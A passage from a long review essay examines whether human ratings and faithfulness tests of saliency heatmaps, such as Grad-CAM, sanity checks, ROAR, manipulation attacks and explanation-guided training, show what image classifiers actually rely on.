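The bias that matters most for trust is that people may judge some types of error more strictly than others. Mohseni and colleagues compared heatmaps that highlighted a lot of background with heatmaps that missed a lot of the animal. From the bottom of the rating scale to the top, the fitted error fell by 0.121 for the background group and by 0.306 for the missing-parts group. They concluded that people are strict about missing parts and pay less attention to highlighted background. However, the background errors had less room to fall because they were smaller to begin with (0.265 at the bottom of the scale, compared with 0.525). In proportion, the two drops were much closer, at 46% and 58%.

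A later experiment with a better design found the same bias. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, had 90 people judge 60 Grad-CAM maps each. For every map, participants saw nine versions with different display settings and selected all those that captured the object, whose outline they could see. A third of the maps spilled over, covering at least 75% of the object but with no more than 25% of their highlighted area on it. Another third stayed mostly on the object but covered no more than 25% of it. Participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled over and 2.41 when it covered too little, even though they had been told that the highlighted regions should largely stay within the object.

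A shortcut would show up in a heatmap as highlighted background. If a classifier recognises dogs partly by their leashes, a faithful heatmap covers the dog and the leash, and raters who tolerate highlighting outside the object will rate it highly. Their tolerance is often reasonable, because Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse and spread past the edges of objects anyway. But a rater can't tell from one heatmap whether the leash is highlighted because of blur or because the classifier used it. Raters tend to penalise missing parts of the object more than highlighted background, even though missing parts are often harmless and highlighted background is more worrying. A classifier that recognises dogs by their heads alone, for example, may be perfectly reliable.

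### How the display changes the judgment

Zhao and colleagues also varied how they drew the maps. Three groups of thirty participants each saw one format: masks, which either show or hide each pixel, contour lines, or heatmaps with a continuous colour scale. When a map spilled over, the mask group accepted an average of 2.63 versions, compared with 3.90 for the heatmap group and 4.24 for the contour group. Heatmaps and contours let people discount the dimmer regions, while a mask makes every visible region look equally important.

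The type of display made little difference when a map overlapped poorly with the object. As the overlap improved, acceptance rose about twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. Participants also accepted fewer versions of maps with complicated heat patterns, especially if the heat extended beyond the object.

The display settings for a single map also had a strong effect. When a map's heat spilled beyond the object, participants preferred a higher cut-off, which hides weak heat. Suppose the leash has a value of 0.4 and the dog's face has a value of 1. A colour scale that starts at 0.2 shows both, while one that starts at 0.5 hides the leash and makes the heatmap look better, even though the classifier and the scores behind the heatmap are unchanged. Raters are therefore partly judging a designer's settings, and a study that doesn't report those settings is hard to interpret.

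The experiment asked participants whether a heatmap captured an object and deliberately did not ask about the classifier. Zhao and colleagues treat this judgment as one stage in how people reason about a model. They tested only Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer classifiers.

### Comparing the heatmap with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes an account of how people interpret a heatmap. They start by assuming that the AI will classify a picture as they would. They then compare the heatmap with the one they would have drawn for each possible label, and shift their guess about the AI's classification towards the label whose imagined heatmap matches best.

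The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is a person's belief, before seeing a heatmap, that the AI will give picture $x$ the label $c$, and $P(c \mid e, x)$ is the belief after seeing heatmap $e$. The comparison enters through

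$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim})\big]$$

where sim is the similarity between the heatmap and the average of what people draw for that label. It is 1 for the same pattern and 0 for no overlap. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly belief falls as the two maps diverge.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a viewer of the dog with the guitar is 70% sure that the AI's answer will be "dog" and 30% sure that it will be "guitar". The heatmap highlights the fretboard, so it has a similarity of 0.8 to what people draw for "guitar" and 0.2 to what they draw for "dog". With $\lambda$ = 3, seeing the heatmap multiplies the viewer's odds of "guitar" over "dog" by exp(3 × 0.6), or about 6, which raises their belief in "guitar" from 30% to 72%.

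Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures, 59 of which the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Participants guessed which of two labels the network had chosen. 41 participants saw no heatmaps and 46 did. Other people drew the important regions for each label. Without heatmaps, participants expected the network to be right in 73% of trials. Heatmaps raised the share of correct guesses by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it slightly when the network was right. The theory's predicted share of correct guesses for each picture had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual share.

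That figure overstates the evidence for the comparison. The theory's starting beliefs come from the group that saw no heatmaps, and these alone predict a good deal. Adding the comparison improved the predictions significantly, but 0.86 measures how well the starting beliefs and the comparison predict together. The drawings are also less natural than they sound. For the true label, Yang and colleagues simply told people to enclose the object, and they excluded 95 of the 160 people in that group because their drawings differed too much from the consensus.

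The experiment tested guesses about labels, so applying the theory to ratings is an extrapolation. If raters make the same comparison, a rating measures plausibility, meaning how closely a heatmap resembles the rater's own idea of the evidence. This would explain why ratings followed the masks more closely than the outlines. But the comparison can't fully explain ratings, because the PASTA ratings showed no correlation with the amount of heat inside the annotators' own boxes.

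Under this theory, step 1 holds only when the rater would mark the right evidence on the image. Nearly anyone can do that for a dog, but a crowd worker can't do it for a tumour on an MRI scan. Even a radiologist would give a lower rating to a heatmap that showed valid evidence unknown to medicine.

Raters may also have a different question in mind from the one the heatmap answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers do not agree on what that question is. "Why dog?", "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" each call for a different heatmap. A good heatmap for the comparison with a Shih-tzu might mark only the upright ears, and a rater thinking of "Why dog?" would complain that most of the animal is missing.

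One solution is to tell raters what to compare the heatmaps with. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of a painting that were relevant to a label such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven heatmaps by how well they reflected those regions. This gives the rankings a clear meaning, but they still measure only plausibility.

*There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because heatmaps are meant for people. This is reasonable if the aim is to make heatmaps readable, but not if the aim is to help people learn about the model.

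### Sixty-five students rate their trust

Researchers still use ratings as evidence of trustworthiness. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students saw heatmaps from classifiers trained in three ways and rated their trust from 1 to 5. The first way was ordinary training, and the second was adversarial training, which also uses pictures altered slightly to fool the classifier. The third added a step that smooths the patterns inside the network. The study used small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

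| Training | Average trust rating | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (clothing / photographs) | Accuracy on altered pictures (clothing / photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 89.9% / 90.9% | 9.5% / 4.8% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 79.9% / 80.5% | 67.7% / 54.3% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.3% / 80.8% | 66.8% / 53.9% |

The students expressed more trust in the classifiers that make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. Those classifiers are far more accurate on altered pictures, so the higher trust would be justified for a user who expects tampering. But the students were judging individual heatmaps and had no way to weigh accuracy on ordinary pictures against accuracy on altered ones.

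The raters' comments suggest that they judged appearance. They called the heatmaps from ordinary training "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones with the comment "better matches the object", as the comparison theory would predict. The heatmaps' measured faithfulness hardly changed with the training method. In the order of the table, it was 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 on clothing and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 on photographs.

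The study can show that a training method produces heatmaps that make students say they trust a classification more. Nearly all of that effect came from adversarial training, since smoothing added only 0.06 points to the trust rating. The study doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. It also can't show that the ratings depended on information about the classifier, because it had no control heatmap, such as a tidy outline of the object made without any classifier.

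A tidier heatmap can be less faithful to what the model used. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), one method produced compact heatmaps tightly fitted to the fingers and another produced broad ones covering the whole hand. The compact heatmaps were less faithful because the classifier used the whole hand.

### Naming the class a heatmap points to

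Asking a question with a right answer avoids some of these problems. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) studied heatmaps for models such as CLIP, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text. Given the word "sheep" and a photograph of a horse and a dog, many heatmap methods highlight the animals anyway. The paper's remedy, OSP, takes the list of numbers that represents "sheep" inside the model, removes the part it shares with related words, and makes the heatmap from what is left.

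To test OSP, Bilgiç and colleagues showed 200 participants heatmaps on photographs with at least two objects, without revealing the word used to produce each heatmap. Participants chose which class the model was focusing on from two objects in the picture and "None of them", then rated their confidence. Four people judged each of the 1,500 heatmaps. Participants identified the class more often, and with more confidence, when the heatmaps used OSP.

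This test checks whether people can tell which word produced a heatmap, and it is better than asking whether they like the heatmap. A method that always highlights the most prominent object might get good ratings, but it would fail this test because it would produce the same heatmap for every word.

The test doesn't show whether the heatmap accurately reflects the model. A program that outlined the named object, and left the picture blank if the object was absent, would help participants score almost perfectly, even though its output would contain no information about CLIP. The test also doesn't measure whether the model classifies pictures correctly, because the right answer is the word the researchers entered, not a decision by the model.

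OSP could hide a real weakness in the model. If the model represents "sheep" and "dog" in similar ways, it may give a photograph of a dog a fairly high score for "sheep", and a "sheep" heatmap that highlights the dog would then be accurate. Removing the overlap makes the heatmap easier to read but may conceal the confusion. The paper also checked faithfulness by adding and removing highlighted pixels, and found small improvements for three methods and practically no change for a fourth. These results give some reassurance about faithfulness, which the naming task could not have provided.

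The "trust" score in this study measures how well the heatmap fits a known answer, rather than willingness to depend on the model. After participants answered, they learned the correct class and rated "How well does the heatmap work to understand the correct answer?" They could then compare the heatmap with their own idea of that object.

Studies that ask people to choose their favourite heatmap have the same limitation. *ShapBPT* (2026) asked 20 people to rank heatmaps from four methods without telling them the methods' names. They preferred the paper's own method, and the paper uses this to support making it the default for similar systems, though it acknowledges that the study is small and preliminary. A larger study would give stronger evidence of the preference, but it still wouldn't show whether the preferred heatmaps are right about the model.

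*MorphoSHAP* (2026) combines a preference question with a stricter naming task. Participants first saw one heatmap beside a copy of the picture that showed only the highlighted region, and had to name the object without a list of options. They then saw the full picture and its label, and chose among four heatmaps. The study kept the visible area equal across methods so that none gained an advantage by revealing more of the picture. Correct answers show that the visible region is enough for a person to recognise the object, but the classifier may still have relied on something else inside that region, or on something outside it that the heatmap failed to mark.

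## Whether a heatmap shows what the model used

Ratings and masks compare a heatmap with people's ideas about the picture, but step 2 of the argument requires the highlighted regions to be the ones the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that agreement with people cannot establish this. They also complained that most papers on explanations never name the property they evaluate, and cited the first version of Mohseni's benchmark as one example.

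### A heatmap made without the classifier

A program could make heatmaps without running the classifier it is supposed to explain. It would find the main object in a photograph and colour it in, with the brightest colour on the face. An ordinary object detector could do most of this. The heatmaps would closely match human-attention masks, and raters would probably give them 8s and 9s.

If a method made heatmaps without running the classifier, replacing the classifier with one that recognises dogs by their leashes, or with one that guesses, would change neither the heatmaps nor their ratings. Reliable and unreliable models would then get high ratings equally often, so a high rating wouldn't change the probability that a model is reliable. Real heatmap methods do run the classifier, but a rater can't see how much the heatmap depends on it.

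Edge detectors come close to this imaginary program. They mark sharp changes in brightness and need neither a classifier nor training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that an edge detector's output looks strikingly similar to the heatmaps of some established methods. The output can highlight features that seem relevant to the predicted class, and the researchers warn that people may mistake the edges for an explanation.

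### Scrambling the network's weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change any heatmap that depends on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test heatmaps. They computed a heatmap for the trained network, then randomized the layers one at a time, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights remained. After randomizing each layer, they computed the heatmap again and measured how similar it was to the original.

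A second test used a network trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network can only guess the labels of new pictures. If a method produces the same heatmaps for it as for a network trained on the correct labels, those heatmaps reveal nothing about how pictures relate to labels.

The two methods that passed were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backprop also computes the gradient, but it discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed because its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's heatmap by Grad-CAM's, failed for the same reason.

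Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one and multiplies them by the pixel values. After several rounds of randomization, a bird was still recognisable in its heatmap, although the pattern of pixels counting for and against the class no longer resembled the original. The multiplication lets the picture show through even when the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake such heatmaps from a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones, and a rater who sees a neat bird is even less likely to notice the problem.

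Passing this test is only weak evidence in a method's favor. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that random noise gets excellent scores because two noise patterns never resemble each other, which gives methods with noisy heatmaps an unfair advantage. The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. On one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

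A heatmap that fails the test may still be faithful. Suppose the lower layers of a network don't respond to a plain lawn. The layers above them can't respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful heatmap must leave the lawn dark before and after the upper layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues also found that randomizing one layer of ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the old ones, because some connections bypass that layer. A faithful heatmap should then stay similar.

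The choice of task matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) got more encouraging results using pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape. It trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heatmaps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and they looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original test to a vision transformer designed to produce heatmaps from its patches, and found that randomizing the weights changed those heatmaps a great deal.

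### Deleting or keeping the highlighted pixels

Weight randomization shows whether a heatmap depends on the network at all. To check whether the heatmap marks the pixels the network used, researchers usually alter the marked pixels and measure how much the class score changes.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "dog". One heatmap highlights the dog's face and another highlights the leash. Greying out the face lowers the score to 0.80, and greying out the leash lowers it to 0.25. In the reverse test, which keeps only the highlighted region, the face alone scores 0.20 and the leash alone 0.75. Both tests favour the leash heatmap, which raters would dislike. For a highlighted region $R$ in picture $x$, the two measures are

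$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\text{without }R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_{\text{only }R})$$

where $s$ is the class score. A faithful heatmap should have high comprehensiveness (0.65 for the leash, 0.10 for the face) and, despite the name, a low value for sufficiency (0.15 and 0.70). Other versions delete or restore the pixels in steps, as the faithfulness test in *Saliency-Bench* does.

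These tests need no human judgement, which is their main advantage over ratings. The usual objection is that removing a region also damages the picture, creating an image unlike any the classifier has seen, such as a dog with a grey rectangle over its face. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant colour, and the accuracy of the network ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived, but the first network had been unable to use it.

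### Retraining on the damaged pictures

Hooker and colleagues' solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the pixels that a heatmap method ranks highest from every training and test picture. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. Because the network was trained on pictures with pixels deleted in the same way, a large drop in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels were informative. They trained five networks for each heatmap method and level of deletion, on three collections of pictures.

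The plain gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients did worse than deleting pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. Two methods that combine heatmaps from many noisy copies of the picture, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested it on small photographs and found it among the best methods.

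Retraining solves one problem, but it means that the network being tested is no longer the one the heatmap explained. Suppose the original classifier uses the leash, but a collar would have served equally well. A faithful heatmap marks the leash, so the leash is removed from every picture, and the new network learns to use the collar instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the heatmap scores poorly even though it was faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can have this effect, and they delete increasing shares of the pixels partly to detect it.

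The test also gives better scores to heatmaps that mark pixels in one solid patch. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each picture in a set of bird pictures. The retrained network was still 71% accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28% accurate when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Neither pattern contains any information about a classifier, but a network can make up for scattered gaps much more easily than for the loss of a whole part, such as the bird's head.

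Blurring a heatmap turns scattered dots into blobs and cannot add information about the classifier, but Song and colleagues found that it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring made no consistent difference to Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, but that coarseness may help explain Grad-CAM's good results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* tested this by smoothing its own method's heatmaps, and the method then did about as well as Grad-CAM.

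Song and colleagues also prove that a heatmap with no information about the model can outscore one that identifies exactly what the model uses. For example, the imaginary object-colouring program would probably get an excellent score, because it would delete the whole dog from every dog picture and leave the retrained network little to learn from. Retraining measures which parts of a picture are informative about the label, which is close to what human-attention masks record. A good score on both is therefore weaker support for step 2 than it seems.

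### Changing the heatmap but not the prediction

If a heatmap shows what a decision was based on, two nearly identical pictures with the same prediction should have similar heatmaps. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, deliberately broke this pattern. They started with a picture $x$ and a target heatmap $h^t$ of their choice, and searched for an altered picture $x'$ that made this sum small:

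$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the difference between the altered picture's heatmap and the target. The second is the change in the network's outputs, weighted by $\gamma$. The search adjusted the pixels slightly at each of a few thousand steps.

Researchers manipulated heatmaps by making hardly visible changes to the pictures. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and made another heatmap spell out that it had been manipulated. This worked for all six heatmap methods they tried, with 100 pictures for each. Every predicted class stayed the same, and the model's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

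So ratings can change even when nothing a person could observe about the decision has changed. A rater might give the original dog's heatmap a 9 and the altered copy's a 2, although the two photographs look alike and have the same predicted probabilities. Altering a photograph can also raise the rating, since whoever alters it can choose a target heatmap that people like.

The experiment does not show that ordinary heatmaps are arbitrary. The manipulation takes deliberate work and access to the network, and Dombrowski and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or any vision transformer. They could largely recover the original heatmaps by smoothing the network's response before computing the gradient. The heatmap of an altered picture may also show that picture's gradient correctly. In that case the mistake is to treat the gradient as the basis of the decision, because the gradient can change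 sharply between two pictures that the network classifies the same way.

A model's owner can achieve a similar effect without altering any pictures. Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and a classifier's behaviour on the other arrangements doesn't affect its predictions for photographs. But the gradient also measures how the classifier's output would change if the pixels shifted slightly into an arrangement no camera could produce. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that the gradient can take any value while the predictions on real pictures stay the same. An owner could therefore, in principle, take a classifier that relies on a shortcut and train it to produce gradient heatmaps that people rate highly.

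### What an attribution score leaves open

Even without manipulation, some heatmaps cannot answer the questions people ask of them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ for all the pixels add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and for a baseline $b$, such as a black picture:

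$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(b)$$

A heatmap method is linear if, for any model that just adds up a separate effect from each pixel, it scores each pixel as if that pixel's effect were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over the different orders in which features could be added.

Suppose a model's only input is a single pixel, and its output is 0 when the pixel is black (0) and 1 when the pixel is white (1). Completeness requires the white pixel's score to be 1 − 0 = 1. But if the white pixel becomes slightly darker, the output might fall, stay the same or rise, depending on the shape of the curve between black and white. The score is 1 in all three cases, so nobody can use it to work out how the output would change.

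Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens generally. For any complete and linear method, a user who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output responds when a feature varies around its value in the given picture. A score of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature, so a rater who sees a dark leash on such a heatmap can't be sure that the leash doesn't matter.

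The theorem applies only to models from a sufficiently flexible class, such as neural networks, and only when the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. It concerns the worst case over all such models, so a method may still work well on a particular one, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments with ordinary data, including images. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, or the plain gradient when the question is about extremely small changes. It also doesn't apply to LIME and Grad-CAM, because they are not complete in this sense, but that is no evidence that they do better.

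Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly when one has a specific question about it. To learn whether an X-ray classifier uses a watermark, one can change the watermark many times and record the outputs. This is a deletion test for one suspected shortcut, and it needs no heatmap.

### Tests that rank heatmaps in opposite orders

Binder and colleagues found that the various tests of heatmaps disagree. Guided Backprop does very badly when the model's weights are randomized, but it clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when the researchers covered parts of the picture and observed how the output changed.

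Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common measures can contradict one another even when measured without error. Their example has four features, which could be four patches of a picture. The class score is 20 when all four are visible. Deleting one patch at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three heatmaps give the patches different importance scores, and the tests that keep or delete pixels use each heatmap's two highest-scoring patches.

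| Heatmap's scores for patches 1 to 4 | Top two patches | Class score with only those two | Class score without those two | Error in predicting single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 25.5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 28 |

The second heatmap is best if a faithful heatmap should mark patches that are enough to support the prediction, because the score stays highest when only its patches are kept. The third is best if a faithful heatmap should mark patches the prediction depends on, because deleting its patches lowers the score most. The first perfectly predicts the effect of deleting each patch on its own, but it does worst on both other tests.

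The measures disagree because the patches interact. Deleting patch 3 or patch 4 alone barely changes the score, but deleting both lowers it by 19 points. This could happen if the patches showed a dog's two eyes and the classifier needed only one. One number per patch can't fully describe a model with such interactions.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. A bright region in a heatmap could mean "the prediction depends on this" or "this is enough for the prediction", and each meaning needs its own test. They argue that the heatmap's intended use should determine which meaning to test. Someone looking for a shortcut, for instance, would presumably care most about whether the prediction depends on it. Step 2 is ambiguous in the same way, because "what the model used" could have either meaning, and few rating studies tell participants which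 one to judge.

### Predictions computed from the heatmap

One response is to build classifiers whose predictions are computed from their heatmaps, so that nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, propose such a design, called PiNets. The network first produces a coefficient $\pi_i$ for every pixel, and then calculates the class score as

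$$\hat{y} = a + b\sum_i \pi_i(x)\,z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the pixel's value and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The coefficients form the heatmap. If the products add up to 3 over the dog's face, 1 over the leash and 0 elsewhere, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the score is 4, and anyone can check the sum.

Unlike Grad-CAM, this guarantees that the heatmap contributes to the prediction, but the heatmap may still not show the evidence, because an ordinary, opaque network computes the coefficients after processing the whole picture. That network could detect the leash and then put all the weight on the face. The sum would still be correct, even though the leash determined the result. Lobet and Chiaromonte check for this by multiplying the picture by its own heatmap and running the model again. If the model relied on context that the heatmap left out, its accuracy should change.

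One version of their model shows this risk, because it classified pictures of simple shapes accurately while its heatmaps found the relevant shapes barely better than chance. Versions with a better-designed second half outperformed Grad-CAM at finding the shapes, but once the researchers had tuned the brightness threshold for each method, PiNets needed additional training techniques to match Grad-CAM. These comparisons measure whether the heat lies on the right shape, which is again closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned about earlier designs, the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be tested.

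### The case for imperfect heatmaps

Defenders of heatmaps can fairly reply that critics demand too much. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it misdescribes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg consider searching for such counterexamples unproductive and argue for judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for one model and task, or one kind of picture, but useless for another.

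Some evidence suggests that heatmaps show what the model used. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient respond to what a network has learned. In the pictures with two objects, where researchers knew which object determined the label, the heatmaps marked the correct one. Smoothing makes heatmaps harder to manipulate. Researchers can also test a given classifier by deleting the highlighted regions and measuring how its output changes. If the effect is consistent and much larger than the effect of deleting other regions of the same size and shape, that is evidence that the highlighted regions matter.

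An imperfect heatmap can also help researchers decide what to test. If it highlights a hospital tag on an X-ray, a researcher can cover the tag and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the heatmap is wrong, the researcher has lost a few minutes. The risk is greater when the model uses the tag but the heatmap highlights only the lung, because then nobody will think to cover the tag.

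## Whether a human-like heatmap means the right evidence was used

Step 3 of the argument is that a classifier uses the right evidence if its heatmaps are faithful and highlight the regions people would have marked. To test this, researchers need classifiers whose evidence they already know, which they usually create by planting a shortcut in the training pictures.

In a collection of hand X-rays, for example, the shortcut might be a hospital's tag. The tag has nothing to do with a child's age, but if most of the youngest patients come from one hospital, a network can rely on it to estimate age and then fail at another hospital. Networks also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Deciding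 what counts as a shortcut takes knowledge of the subject.

A heatmap could show a shortcut that lies outside the object, but not all shortcuts do. The same paper mentions networks that rely on image texture and on skin tone, and a heatmap that highlights a face can't show that the network used the skin tone there.

### Wolves in the snow

The best-known case of heatmaps exposing a shortcut comes from the 2016 paper in which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

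Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME heatmaps and answered the questions again.

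Before seeing the heatmaps, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Most of the students therefore drew the right conclusion from the heatmaps, as defenders of heatmaps hope people will.

This was an easy case, though. Nearly half of the students had thought of the background without help. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) objects that the classifier had only two classes and an obvious bias, and that the result may not carry over to harder settings. (It also describes all ten predictions as mistakes, which would make the students' initial trust hard to explain.) No group answered twice without seeing heatmaps, so some students may have changed their minds just because they were asked again. The students also never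 judged a good classifier, so the experiment can't show whether heatmaps would have lowered their trust in a good one too. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) later studied wolves and huskies again, with a control group that saw uninformative explanations.

Even at face value, the experiment supports a different inference from step 3. The students saw heat in the wrong place and concluded that the classifier used the wrong evidence, which follows if the marked snow really influenced the classifier. Step 3 infers from heat in the right place that the evidence was right. This also requires that there was no shortcut that the heatmap missed or that lay inside the animal's outline, and studying a classifier that uses snow doesn't show how often that is true.

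### Training a classifier to have better heatmaps

If human-like heatmaps meant good evidence, then making a network's heatmaps more human-like should improve the evidence it uses. This is the hope behind explanation-guided learning, which adds a second term to the quantity that training makes small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$$

The first term measures the errors in classification, the second uses regions that people have marked, and $\lambda$ sets how much the guidance counts.

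Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this idea by planting shortcuts in the data. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs, and the network had to name the garment from ten classes. The class was correlated with a coloured square in the upper left corner in one version of the data, with the kind of background in another, and with a colour tint over the whole picture in a third. At the strongest setting, the shortcut matched the garment in 95% of the training pictures.

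The next test used pictures with the shortcuts assigned at random, so a square matched the garment only one time in ten. Networks trained without guidance used the shortcuts. The more reliable the shortcut had been in training, the better they did on pictures that kept it and the worse they did on the random ones.

Dembinsky and colleagues compared two ways of using the garment's outline to guide the network. The first acts on the heatmap, either by penalising heat outside the garment or by rewarding resemblance to the outline. The second alters the pictures instead, so that the network either also trains on copies that show only the garment or learns to be undecided when a disc covers the garment.

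They measured plausibility mainly by Importance Mass, the share of all heat that falls on the object:

$$\text{IM} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{object}} |h_i|}{\sum_i |h_i|}$$

where $h_i$ is the heat at pixel $i$. If a heatmap has 10 units of heat, with 4 on a shirt and 5 on the coloured square, its Importance Mass is 0.40. Moving 1.4 units from the square to the shirt raises it to 0.54, a gain of 14 percentage points.

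That was also the largest average gain from acting on the heatmap. The same kind of guidance raised accuracy on the random pictures by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on altered pictures raised it by up to 4.8 points, with more modest gains in Importance Mass. The 14 and the 1.6 are on different scales, so the gap between them means little. The 4.8 is a better comparison for the 1.6, because it shows that accuracy had room to rise and that better-looking heatmaps brought at most about a third of the available gain. For each setting, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy on the random pictures, so these accuracy gains are, if anything, overestimates.

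They also measured reliance on the shortcut directly, by showing each network the garment alone and the shortcut alone:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{garment}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

Here $A$ is the network's accuracy on each kind of picture. A network that names 80% of the garments from the garment alone and 30% from the square alone has a 50-point preference for the garment. Training on copies that showed only the garment raised this preference most reliably, especially for the squares and for strongly predictive backgrounds. Acting on the heatmap gave smaller and less consistent improvements. Nothing worked well against the tint, since a copy that shows only the garment still shows the tint on it. The position of a heatmap can't expose this shortcut either, because the heatmap would look perfect even if the network were using the tint in the shirt's pixels.

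The heat can move much further than the accuracy because Dembinsky and colleagues computed the heatmap from the plain gradient during training. Suppose a red square already leads a network to give its answer with full confidence. Making the square slightly less red barely changes the output, so the gradient there is close to zero and the heatmap is dark, even though replacing the square with a blue one would change the answer. The network can therefore satisfy a penalty on heat over the square while still relying on it. If the training picture has no square, the network makes mistakes until it learns something about garments.

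The results fit this account. Plausibility gains carried over well to other gradient heatmaps, but less well to methods such as LIME, which hide whole parts of the picture. The fairwashing theorem showed that a model's owner could in principle deliberately give a bad classifier attractive gradient heatmaps, and explanation-guided learning may sometimes do this by accident. Dembinsky and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

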